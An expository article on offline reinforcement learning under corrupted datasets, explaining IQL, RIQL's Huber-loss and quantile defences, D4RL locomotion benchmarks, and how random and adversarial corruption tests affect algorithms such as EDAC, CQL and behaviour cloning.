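# Robust offline reinforcement learning with quantile value estimates and Huber losses

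## Learning from a fixed dataset, and how its transitions are corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Usually the agent acts, observes the outcome and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn a good way of acting only from a fixed dataset of past experience that people or some other controller collected. This approach suits fields such as robotics, driving and medicine, where records are plentiful and experiments are expensive or dangerous.

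An offline agent cannot collect new data to check its dataset, so if a sensor was faulty or somebody tampered with the rewards, it has no second source to reveal the mistake. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured how badly existing offline algorithms perform on such data and proposed robust implicit Q-learning (RIQL). RIQL adds three defences to an older algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL): normalised observations, a Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme errors, and a deliberately low estimate from a group of value networks.

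### States, actions and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), the probability P(s'|s, a) of each next state s', and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, the action is a list of torques, and the reward depends mostly on forward speed. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step is recorded as a transition (s, a, r, s'), and an offline dataset is a collection of N transitions.

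The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the setting that Yang and colleagues use, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards, so

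Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s')],

where E averages over the possible next states. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than the state's reference value.

Problems of realistic size have too many states and actions to list Q in a table, so a neural network, the critic, estimates it. Each training step takes a transition and moves the critic's output for (s, a) towards the bootstrapped target, r + γV(s'). The target combines one measured reward, r, with an estimate of later rewards from the same training process. Bootstrapping greatly reduces the data needed, since an agent can learn about a long future from single steps, but it also carries errors from one record to others.

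A chain of three states illustrates this. The agent always moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end. The first two steps give a reward of 0, the last gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. The dataset contains one transition per step. Suppose the transition from B lists an unrelated state instead of C as the next state, and the value network's estimate for that state is 50.

| State | Correct value | Value after the error |
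|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 |
| A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |

All three rewards and everything in A's own transition are correct, yet A's value is five times too high. If A also had an exit with a guaranteed reward of 20, the agent would reject it for a path worth 8.1. The error is multiplied by γ with each step back from the bad record, so at γ = 0.99 half of it remains 69 steps earlier.

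A wrong reward propagates backwards in the same way, but the initial error is normally smaller. If true rewards lie between −R and R, then true values lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). Swapping one legitimate reward for another can therefore shift a target by at most 2R, while swapping one legitimate next state for another can shift it by up to 2γR/(1 − γ), or 198R at γ = 0.99, because the value of a next state includes all later rewards. An altered next state may also resemble nothing in the dataset, and the network's value estimate for it can then fall outside the bounds on true values.

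### Learning without trying things out

Even with uncorrupted data, the central difficulty of offline learning is that the critic can overestimate actions missing from the dataset. Classical Q-learning assumes that the agent will pick the best action in the next state, so its target is r + γ · max Q(s', a'), with the maximum over all actions a'. Most of those actions never occur in the dataset at that state, so the critic has to extrapolate their values. Some of its guesses are too high, and the maximum selects those. An online agent would soon try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't do this, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) points to earlier experiments in which the critics' values diverged even though the data came from an expert. *Robust Policy Expansion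 for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) still describes avoiding such out-of-distribution actions as the key challenge of the offline setting.

The problem is worse when the dataset has poor coverage, meaning that it contains few of the states and actions that a policy would visit. Offline algorithms generally deal with poor coverage either by keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, which generated the data, or by assigning pessimistic values to unfamiliar actions. Both approaches treat staying close to the dataset as safe, but Yang and colleagues point out that a policy that stays close to corrupted data also stays close to the corruption. IQL relies on the dataset even more, because its training targets use only actions that the dataset contains.

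The simplest way to stay close to the dataset is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. Cloning does not use r or s', so reward corruption and dynamics corruption do not affect it. In the random-corruption tests of Yang and colleagues, it lost on average only 0.4% of its clean-data performance. However, it copies good and bad actions alike, so the policy performs only about as well as the behaviour that produced the data.

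Value-based methods can do better because they recombine experience. Fu and colleagues give the example of a dataset with one trajectory from A to B and another from B to C. An agent that knows the value of being at B can stitch the two together and travel from A to C, although no recorded trajectory covers the whole trip. But stitching relies on bootstrapped targets, which also spread the error from a wrong next state. An algorithm that avoids bootstrapping to protect itself from bad records therefore loses the main reason to prefer it to imitation.

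### How far one record can move an estimate

Suppose ten transitions describe the same action in nearly the same state, and their targets are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The mean and the median (the midpoint of the sorted list) are both 10. If an error changes the 12 to 120, the mean rises to 20.8, which is higher than any of the nine correct targets, but the median stays at 10. If the error changes it to 1,200 instead, the mean rises to 128.8 and the median is still 10.

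The influence of a record is how far the estimate moves when only that record changes. An error in one of ten numbers moves the mean by a tenth of the error, so a record's influence on the mean has no limit. Its influence on the median is limited, because once a number is far above the others, raising it further doesn't change the median.

Loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, show the same contrast. The mean is the value m that minimises the sum of squared errors (x − m)², so each record pulls on m in proportion to its distance. The median minimises the sum of absolute errors |x − m|, under which every record pulls equally hard. IQL trains its critic with a squared error, so the critic's estimate acts like a mean of the targets from nearby records. RIQL uses the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones.

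The median stops protecting against corruption once half the records are bad. If five of the ten targets become 1,200, it jumps to 605. It can also be a poor estimate of the expected return when extreme values are genuine. If the action really does return 120 one time in ten, the expected return is 20.8, and the median of 10 is much too low. The number alone doesn't show whether a 120 is a lucky outcome or a logging error.

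### The datasets and the normalised score

Nearly all the evidence on corrupted offline data comes from one benchmark, D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning). Fu and colleagues built it from simulators because a new policy takes actions that nobody recorded, so measuring its performance requires running it, which is hard on a real system. The tests of RIQL mostly use HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, three locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each task, D4RL offers datasets of different quality. The "medium" dataset contains one million samples from a moderately competent policy, obtained by stopping training early. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced in training up to that level. "Medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert demonstrations and weaker data.

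Yang and colleagues used the medium-replay datasets for their main experiments, arguing that such varied data better represent real scenarios. These datasets are small by deep learning standards. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, list 202,000 transitions for HalfCheetah, 302,000 for Walker2d and 402,000 for Hopper in the version both papers use.

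Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so D4RL rescales them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and 100 matches an expert. In the locomotion tasks, the expert is an agent trained with the online algorithm soft actor-critic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the random and expert returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0. A HalfCheetah policy with a return of 5,000 therefore scores 42.5, and one point of score is worth about 124 points of return. The return in this formula is undiscounted, although training maximises a discounted one. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100 because a policy can do worse than random actions or better than the reference expert.

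All datasets for one task share the same two anchors, so an algorithm that learns from medium-replay data may score well under 100 even without corruption. A low score under corruption is therefore not enough by itself to determine how much the corruption lowered it, so Yang and colleagues also report the percentage by which each algorithm falls below its own clean-data score. Readers need both figures, because behaviour cloning had the smallest percentage loss under random corruption but averaged only 23.7 points.

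### What goes wrong in real data

Each element of a transition has its own ways of going bad.

- **State.** Sensors drift, saturate and fail, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, name sensors and human input as the usual origins of noisy datasets. An alteration of the recorded s is observation corruption.
- **Action.** He and colleagues mention robot controllers that learn from images and verbal instructions, for which human annotators may add incorrect trajectories, by accident or on purpose. A policy that imitates such a trajectory copies the wrong movements.
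- **Reward.** Yang and colleagues take their example from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a language model's answers and the ratings serve as rewards. An annotator may give a harmful answer a high rating.
- **Next state.** A recorder that drops a frame will store the state of two steps later as the next one. Even D4RL had a related fault. *Value Memory Graph* (2022) reports that newer versions of its datasets fixed wrong termination steps. At a true ending the target is r alone, so a missed ending adds γV(s') for a future that does not exist. An alteration of the recorded s' is dynamics corruption, because it makes the environment seem to respond differently to the action.

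All of these faults occur in training. The policy learns from a corrupted dataset and then runs in a normal environment, which tests how much it learned despite the corruption. Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning studies the reverse case, in which the training data are clean and the disturbance comes at test time. Xu and colleagues ran test-time trials as well. They gave the running agent either a state shifted at random within a small box around the true one, or whichever of 50 such states most changed a reference policy's action. A method can do well in one case and fail in the other. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a method that denoises observations during use but needs clean data to train on. RIQL's scores come from the training-time case. After training on corrupted data, each agent ran for ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps in an undamaged simulator, and the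 reported figures average four random seeds. These scores don't measure how a policy would perform if its sensors failed after deployment.

### The standard corruption tests

Yang and colleagues corrupt clean D4RL data. The corruption rate c is the fraction of transitions they alter, and the corruption scale ε sets how strongly they alter each one. The main experiments use c = 0.3 and ε = 1, so in HalfCheetah 60,600 of the 202,000 transitions are corrupted. In the table, hats mark altered values, std(s) is the standard deviation of each state dimension over the whole dataset, and η is a vector of random numbers, each uniform between −ε and ε. Q_p and π_p are the critic and policy of an agent trained beforehand on the clean data.

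| Element | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| State s | ŝ = s + η · std(s) | ŝ minimises Q_p(ŝ, a) within ε · std(s) of s |
| Action a | â = a + η · std(a) | â minimises Q_p(s, â) within ε · std(a) of a |
| Reward r | r̂ uniform on [−30ε, 30ε] | r̂ = −εr |
| Next state s' | ŝ' = s' + η · std(s') | ŝ' minimises Q_p(ŝ', π_p(ŝ')) within ε · std(s') of s' |

The random noise on states and actions is moderate. A uniform variable between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58, so at ε = 1 a typical disturbance is a little over half the natural spread of that dimension. But because the noise is independent across dimensions, joint angles and velocities that were consistent with each other may no longer describe a pose the robot could take.

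The random test corrupts rewards differently, replacing the true reward with a number between −30 and 30. Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because they noticed that offline algorithms tend to tolerate small random errors in rewards and fail only under large ones. For comparison, the HalfCheetah expert earns about 12 per step (12,135 over 1,000 steps).

The adversarial tests use an agent trained with EDAC, an offline algorithm that uses a group of critics, and take the average of its critics as Q_p. The attack uses projected gradient descent. It starts with a random vector z whose entries lie between −ε and ε and sets ŝ = s + z · std(s). It then takes 100 gradient steps of size 0.01 on z to lower Q_p, clipping the entries of z back into that range after every step. The same loop produces the altered actions and next states.

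The effect of lowering Q_p on the learner depends on which element is altered. Altering the next state makes it look worse than the true one, which lowers the target and makes a good action appear bad. Altering the action leaves the target unchanged but pairs a good outcome with an action to which the reference critic assigns a low value. Any method that imitates well-rewarded actions will then tend to imitate that one. Altering the state similarly pairs an ordinary outcome with a state that should have led to a bad one.

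This adversary has the advantage of access to the clean dataset and a trained critic, but it does not adapt to the algorithm under test. The code that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) released computes the altered states and actions once, to attack EDAC's critics, and reuses them in later training runs. Good scores against this attack are therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows that the victim will use RIQL. Xu and colleagues attack with a pretrained IQL agent instead of EDAC, so adversarial scores from the two papers are hard to compare directly.

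The reward tests are milder than they look because, at the main settings, they shrink the expected reward without changing its sign. In the random test, the substituted rewards average zero, so replacing a fraction c of records makes the expected recorded reward for any state and action (1 − c)r, or 0.7r at the main settings. In the adversarial test it is (1 − c − cε)r, or 0.4r. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the harm to the learner comes from the scatter of recorded rewards around their average. The sign would flip only if c(1 + ε) exceeded 1, which at ε = 1 means corrupting more than half the records. This holds because the corrupted records are chosen at random. The standard tests don't include targeted corruption, such as an annotator who consistently rewards one type of harmful answer. That annotator can corrupt far fewer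 records overall and still completely reverse the incentive for that type.

The mixed test corrupts all four elements of the transitions. Yang and colleagues add noise to the states of a random fraction c of the transitions, then draw a new random fraction for each of the actions, rewards and next states. Because the draws are independent, some transitions are corrupted in several elements and others in none. They used rates of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, the share of transitions left intact is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so most of the dataset has at least one corrupted element. Their mixed test uses only random corruption. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) adds an adversarial version. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*,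 still use random and adversarial corruption of D4RL data, and single out observation and mixed corruption as the cases in which even robust algorithms fail.

### One state, stored twice

The largest simplification in these tests is that Yang and colleagues alter s and s' independently. In a stored trajectory, the next state of step 56 is also the state of step 57, and a log of the episode holds it once, so a gyroscope glitch at that moment corrupts both the target of one transition and the input of the next.

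Xu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested the Decision Transformer, a model that reads a sequence of states, actions and rewards and predicts the next action. Because such a model has no separate input for s', they corrupted trajectories before splitting them into transitions, which leaves states, actions and rewards as the three independent elements. Liu and colleagues adopted the same format.

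The same percentage means different things in the two formats. If 30% of transitions have a false s, the other 70% have two correct states, and even the corrupted transitions keep their true reward and next state. If 30% of the states in a trajectory are false, only about 49% (0.7²) of transitions have two correct states. "State corruption at 30%" in the papers by Xu and Liu is therefore more severe than "observation corruption at 30%" in the RIQL paper.

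Altering s and s' independently creates a mismatch that ordinary sensor faults do not. As long as the records stay in order, each s' should equal the s of the next record, except at the end of an episode. Comparing the two would expose nearly every altered state in the tests of Yang and colleagues, with very little computation. RIQL's defences do not use this comparison, so its scores do not depend on the mismatch. The comparison is still worth running first on a suspect dataset, because it catches faults that affect only one of the two copies, such as dropped frames, misplaced episode boundaries, and bugs in the software that cuts logs into transitions. It misses bad sensor readings, which make both copies equally wrong and so produce observation corruption and dynamics corruption together.

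## Why implicit Q-learning is the starting point

Comparing the two copies of each state catches some faults but misses bad sensor readings, false rewards and wrong actions, so the training algorithm has to tolerate them. Yang and colleagues built their defences on implicit Q-learning (IQL) because it kept more of its clean-data score on corrupted data than any other value-based algorithm they compared. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) had designed IQL for a different problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. They wanted to improve on the recorded behaviour without evaluating the critic at actions outside the dataset.

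### The three losses

Classical Q-learning's target takes the maximum over actions. A cautious alternative uses the next action recorded in the dataset, so that the target is r + γQ(s', a'). The critic then learns the value of the behaviour policy, including its mistakes. IQL aims for a value between these two, a V(s) that reflects the better recorded actions in each state.

To get it, the value network minimises

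L_V = E[ |τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ],

where E averages over recorded pairs of state and action, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At the usual setting, τ = 0.7, the squared error has a weight of 0.7 when V(s) is below the value of the recorded action and 0.3 when it is above. V(s) therefore settles higher than the average, at the 0.7-expectile of the recorded actions' values. The critic minimises an ordinary squared error,

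L_Q = E[ (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))² ],

and the policy maximises

J_π = E[ exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s) ].

Without the exponential factor, J_π would be the behaviour cloning objective. The factor gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, and β, usually 3, sets how much more. In practice, IQL trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to train V and the policy, to guard against overestimation. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still describes the algorithm in this form and gives 0.7 as the typical τ.

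None of these formulas evaluates an action outside the dataset. V(s') depends only on the state, and Q and π are evaluated only at recorded state-action pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this in-sample learning. Neither value loss includes the policy, so a bad policy cannot make the value estimates worse, and it makes no difference whether the policy is trained alongside them or afterwards.

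IQL avoids extrapolating to actions outside the dataset, but it may still have to extrapolate to unseen states. It trains V on the recorded state s of each transition, and these states include almost every intact next state s'. When dynamics corruption changes s', V has to extrapolate to a state it was not trained on.

IQL uses a separate value network because, as Kostrikov and colleagues explain, applying the asymmetric loss directly to the targets r + γQ(s', a') would make a lucky outcome look like a good action. Suppose an action leads to 100 one time in ten and to 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 10, but the 0.7-expectile of its outcomes is 20.6. IQL averages over outcomes in the critic and takes the expectile only across actions. A logging error that produces a high target looks just like luck, so this separation also keeps the asymmetric loss from acting directly on such errors, though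 the critic's squared loss still averages them in. With continuous actions, hardly any two records share exactly the same action, so a false target is diluted only as far as the network generalises from similar records.

Ready-made implementations of IQL can differ from the original formulas. PyTorch's *IQLLoss* defaults to a smooth L1 loss, a form of Huber loss, instead of the original squared error. An IQL baseline built on it may therefore already include a version of RIQL's Huber loss defence.

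### An expectile is not a robust average

Expectiles and quantiles sound alike and respond very differently to outliers. The τ-expectile of a list of numbers is the point m at which τ times the total distance to the numbers above it equals 1 − τ times the total distance to the numbers below it. Suppose five recorded actions in one state have the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100. At τ = 0.7,

0.7 × (100 − m) = 0.3 × 4m, so m = 70 / 1.9 ≈ 36.8.

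The 0.7-quantile is the smallest value in the list for which at least 70% of the values are at or below it. Four of the five values are 0, so the 0.7-quantile is 0.

| Level | Expectile of 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | Quantile | Expectile of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1,000 | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 36.8 | 0 | 368.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 69.2 | 100 | 692.3 | 1,000 |

Making the largest value ten times larger makes every expectile ten times larger, because an expectile depends on how far away each number is. A quantile, such as the median, depends only on how many numbers lie on each side. However, high quantiles break down with fewer outliers than the median does. In the last row of the table, one outlier in five values is enough to break a high quantile.

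The 0.7-expectile is more sensitive to high outliers than the mean is. If one of five values is a high outlier, each point added to it raises the expectile by 0.37 and the mean by only 0.2. Low outliers affect the expectile less than the mean. For the values 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0, the expectile is 90.3 and the mean is 80. But the influence of both high and low outliers on the expectile is unlimited. The expectile step therefore does not protect against corrupted data, and it makes the damage worse when a false record makes an action look too good. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* describes the high expectile as giving "more conservative value estimates" than a simple average, but its estimates are less conservative than the average and conservative only compared with the maximum.

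Kostrikov and colleagues note that quantiles would also have worked in their derivation of implicit Q-learning. They preferred a single expectile because it needs only a small change to the usual squared error, and they found that it performed somewhat better than quantile regression. Robustness played no part in this choice, and their experiments used the D4RL datasets without added corruption.

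The parameter τ controls how far the value estimates go beyond average behaviour. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the value of the behaviour policy, and Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best action that the dataset supports. This matters most in AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and few or no recorded trajectories come close to the best route. With τ = 0.9 and β = 10, IQL's scores on six of these tasks totalled 378.0. CQL (conservative Q-learning), which lowers the critic's estimates for unseen actions, reached 303.6, and a method that improves on the behaviour policy only once reached 125.3. On nine locomotion datasets, where stitching matters less, IQL with τ = 0.7 and CQL had almost the same totals, 692.4 and 698.5.

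Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a higher τ makes the optimisation harder, and in the implementation tests of *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ cut IQL's total return by 16.2%. A higher τ also gives outliers more influence, as the table shows, which is a problem when the data are suspect. Yang and colleagues kept τ = 0.7 and β = 3 in all their experiments.

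### Copying actions by weight

The five-action example also shows how weighted imitation works. If we divide the values by 100, they become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and V(s) becomes 0.368. The good action then has an advantage of 0.632, and each of the others has −0.368. With β = 3, the weights exp(β × advantage) are 6.65 for the good action and 0.33 for each of the others. The good action gets 83% of the total weight, whereas behaviour cloning would give it 20%. At β = 0, IQL's policy step is the same as cloning, and at β = 10 the good action gets more than 99% of the weight.

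Without the division by 100, the good action's advantage would be 63.2 and its weight would be e^190. Kostrikov and colleagues cap weights at 100 and, for locomotion tasks, divide all rewards by the difference between the best and worst returns in the dataset. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* measured a 17.2% drop in total return when IQL ran without reward normalisation. But the divisor depends on only two trajectories, the best and the worst. In a suspect dataset, one trajectory with absurd rewards can shrink every other reward and bring the policy closer to plain cloning. Anyone who uses this normalisation should check those two trajectories first.

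For their main results, Yang and colleagues use a deterministic policy, which outputs one action per state. Maximising J_π then means minimising exp(β × advantage) · ‖a − π(s)‖², and the best output is a weighted mean of the actions recorded in similar states. They found this version of IQL generally did better on corrupted data than the original, which outputs a normal distribution over actions.

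### How the algorithms fared on corrupted data

Yang and colleagues compared IQL with algorithms that handle unseen actions in other ways. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced EDAC, which trains a group of critics and uses their lowest estimate. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proposed MSG, whose policy maximises the mean of the critics' estimates minus their standard deviation. SQL (sparse Q-learning) is closely related to IQL and also learns only from recorded actions. The table gives the 2023 results on medium-replay data at c = 0.3 and ε = 1, averaged over three locomotion tasks and the four corrupted elements.

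| Algorithm | Average score, random corruption | Loss from clean score, random | Loss from clean score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 46.0% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 69.9% |

EDAC is one of the strongest algorithms in the table on clean data. An and colleagues report scores of 61.3, 101.0 and 87.1 for it on the clean medium-replay versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where Kostrikov and colleagues report 44.2, 94.7 and 73.9 for IQL. But with random corruption, EDAC averaged slightly less than behaviour cloning. Corruption rates below 30% can also hurt it. On Walker2d, Yang and colleagues found EDAC and MSG highly sensitive to altered observations, rewards or next states at a rate of only 10%. The random column is a fairer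 comparison than the adversarial one, because the adversarial attack used EDAC's own critics, which put EDAC at an added disadvantage.

Although IQL leads on average, EDAC beat it on all three tasks under random action corruption, with a mean of 77.1 against 63.3. EDAC's Hopper score of 100.8 in that setting was as good as on clean data. IQL also failed almost completely on Hopper under random dynamics corruption, scoring 1.3. Its average is higher because its scores dropped only moderately in most settings, especially under observation and reward corruption.

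Behaviour cloning's performance drops very little, in large part because six of the twelve test settings alter only rewards or next states, which it does not use.

### Penalties for unseen actions miss false records

EDAC and MSG rely on disagreement between critics. All the critics train on the same records, so their estimates converge at recorded actions but extrapolate differently at unseen ones. Disagreement therefore indicates a lack of data, and a low combined estimate discourages the policy from choosing those actions. An and colleagues measured the penalty from taking the minimum and found it much larger for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise justifies the minimum as a way to stop overestimates of out-of-distribution actions from spreading.

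The critics train to fit every record in the dataset, including false ones. Suppose five critics estimate the value of an unseen action as 5, 10, 25, 40 and 55. Their mean is 27 and their minimum is 5, so using the minimum imposes a penalty of 22. Now suppose a recorded action is worth 20, but a false reward raised its target to 80. The critics might estimate its value as 78, 79, 80, 80 and 81. The penalty is then only 1.6, and the policy prefers the action with the false reward.

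The same holds for MSG's rule. If a false reward raises every critic's estimate by d, it raises the mean by d and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the mean minus the standard deviation also rises by d. Ghasemipour and colleagues gave each critic its own target, r + γQ(s', π(s')), because they had shown that a shared pessimistic target can produce estimates that are too optimistic. Separate targets do not help against a false record, since they all use the same r and s'. In practice the critics do not agree perfectly on false records, and RIQL uses the remaining disagreement.

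EDAC and MSG also let errors compound. Their targets contain the policy's own action in the next state, so a wrong critic leads to a wrong policy, which changes the next round of targets. IQL does not have this loop. EDAC and MSG also lack a policy term that ties the policy to recorded actions. An and colleagues found that EDAC chooses from a wider range of actions than CQL and counted this as an advantage, which it is on clean data. But if false records have distorted the critic, the same freedom lets the policy move to wherever the distortion is greatest. The scores don't show how much each mechanism contributed to the collapse.

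### Is imitation the source of the robustness?

To find out which part of IQL makes it robust, Yang and colleagues altered one part at a time and trained on Hopper and Walker2d data with mixed corruption at c = 0.1 and ε = 1. At c = 0.1, about two thirds (0.9⁴) of the transitions remain intact.

| Variant | How it learns values | How it learns the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IQL | Expectile, τ = 0.7 | Weighted imitation | Better than the three variants below |
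| τ = 0.5 | Average over recorded actions | Weighted imitation | Below standard IQL |
| No expectile | Target r + γQ(s', π(s')) | Weighted imitation | Below standard IQL |
| Policy gradient | Expectile | Maximises Q(s, π(s)) | Nearly zero, far below behaviour cloning |

Performance collapsed in the variant that kept the expectile but dropped imitation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the expectile improves performance but imitation is the key to robustness. They support this with a theorem that bounds the harm corruption can do to IQL.

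Their verdict on the expectile agrees with the arithmetic above. Their conclusion about imitation needs a control they do not describe, which is to train the same variants on clean data. A policy that only maximises Q(s, π(s)) will favour overrated unseen actions even when the data is clean. Soft actor-critic, the online algorithm on which EDAC builds, trains its policy in this way. When An and colleagues trained it on clean medium-replay data, it scored 0.8 on HalfCheetah, 7.4 on Hopper and −0.4 on Walker2d. The comparison is inexact because soft actor-critic also uses unseen actions in its targets, while the policy-gradient variant does not. Still, the variant might well have scored near zero without any corruption. If so, the experiment would show nothing specific about corruption, only that offline learning needs some tie to recorded actions, which was already known.

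A better test would keep the policy close to the data by a method other than weighted imitation. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that IQL's values can also train a policy that maximises Q with an added behaviour-cloning term. If that policy also withstood corruption, the robustness would come from staying near the data in general, rather than from weighted imitation. The "no expectile" variant also changes two things at once, since it removes the separate value network and brings unseen actions into the targets.

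The main comparison is evidence against the strong claim that robustness comes from weighted imitation. Yang and colleagues also class SQL as weighted imitation, yet its performance fell more than CQL's under random corruption. With corrupted observations, SQL scored 4.1, 0.6 and 5.2 on the three tasks, compared with 21.4, 27.2 and 52.0 for IQL. EDAC, which uses no imitation, did best under random action corruption.

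Because the policy is trained to imitate recorded actions, the critic's errors about unrecorded actions, however large, do not push the policy towards them. This removes one way that corruption can ruin a policy, probably an important one given how EDAC and MSG fared. Corruption can still affect the policy through the recorded actions themselves and through the weights.

### What imitation cannot resist

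A policy that imitates the data copies false actions along with true ones. The adversarial action test makes this worse by pairing good outcomes with bad actions. The critic learns high values for these false actions, so their advantages are high and the policy step gives them large weights.

Suppose the four ordinary records in the five-action example contain a torque of 0.2, and the record with the high value contains a false torque of −0.8. A cloned policy would output the unweighted mean, 0. IQL gives the false action 83% of the weight and outputs about −0.63. The weighting that lets IQL improve on cloning makes it more vulnerable to the false record here. The cap of 100 limits the damage only loosely, because one record can still count as much as a hundred records with zero advantage.

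Random noise on actions is far less harmful than adversarial changes because it has no preferred direction, so errors in similar records largely cancel in the weighted mean. An adversary chooses every change to lower values, so those errors need not cancel. Consistent with this, IQL averaged 63.3 under random action corruption and 31.0 under adversarial corruption. When Yang and colleagues doubled the corruption scale to ε = 2 on Walker2d, IQL scored 69.9 with random noise and 3.0 with adversarial changes. Anyone using a dataset with noisy actions should therefore check whether the errors lean in one direction. A miscalibrated actuator or an annotator with a consistent bias resembles the adversarial case more than the random one.

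The weights can fail even when every recorded action is correct. Under random dynamics corruption, plain cloning scores 19.5 on Hopper, while IQL scores 1.3 imitating the same intact state-action pairs. Bad weights are therefore worse than none, because they can concentrate the policy on a few poor actions that cloning would have averaged with better ones. The damage can only have come through the critic and the value network, where squared error puts no limit on the influence of a single extreme target, and the exponential then magnifies the mistake.

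## Limiting the pull of extreme targets with the Huber loss

Yang and colleagues traced IQL's collapse under dynamics corruption to the distribution of the critic's targets, r + γV(s'). They trained IQL for three million steps on clean and corrupted data, collected 2,048 samples and compared the targets. Reward corruption hardly changed the distribution, but dynamics corruption gave it a heavy tail, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. RIQL therefore replaces the critic's squared error with the Huber loss.

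### Measuring heavy tails

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a sample are:

kurtosis = mean of (X − X̄)⁴ / (mean of (X − X̄)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power makes distant values dominate the numerator, so a few extreme values can raise the ratio. The ten targets used earlier (8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12) have a kurtosis of 2.5. Changing the 12 to 120 raises the kurtosis to 8.1, but it stays at 8.1 if the 12 becomes 1,200, because the outlier also inflates the denominator. Kurtosis therefore describes the shape of a distribution and is a poor measure of the size of the errors.

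A low kurtosis also doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. If 30% of the targets share one absurd value and the rest share a correct one, the kurtosis is only 1.8, lower than for a normal distribution.

The difference arises because a false next state can shift a target much further than a false reward can. A HalfCheetah expert has a value near 1,200 at γ = 0.99, and a false reward between −30 and 30 is small compared with the spread of such targets.

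The critic, however, trains on the difference between each target and its own estimate for that state and action, not on the pooled spread of targets. If the correct target is 1,200 and the critic is usually accurate to within a few points, an error of 30 in the target is an extreme outlier for that record, even though it barely affects the kurtosis of all targets together. This would explain why the Huber loss helped against both reward and dynamics corruption when Yang and colleagues removed RIQL's defences one at a time, although only dynamics corruption had produced heavy tails.

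Yang and colleagues also found that higher kurtosis in the targets generally went with lower returns. But they measured kurtosis after training, when the value network that supplies the targets had already learned from corrupted records, so the heavy tails could be partly a result of the failure. Better evidence that heavy tails matter is that IQL performed much better under dynamics corruption when the researchers changed only its critic loss to a Huber loss.

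He and colleagues repeated the measurement on Hopper with 5,000 samples after two million training steps, and extended it to the policy. They also found that the critic's targets become heavy-tailed mainly under dynamics corruption. The policy's action distribution became heavy-tailed under other kinds of corruption too, and more so for RIQL than for IQL. They suggest that RIQL reduces the problem in the critic but worsens it in the policy. They compared the complete algorithms, so the Huber loss may not be the cause. Heavy tails in the policy matter little in offline tests, where the agent always takes its most probable action, but they matter more when a policy has to explore.

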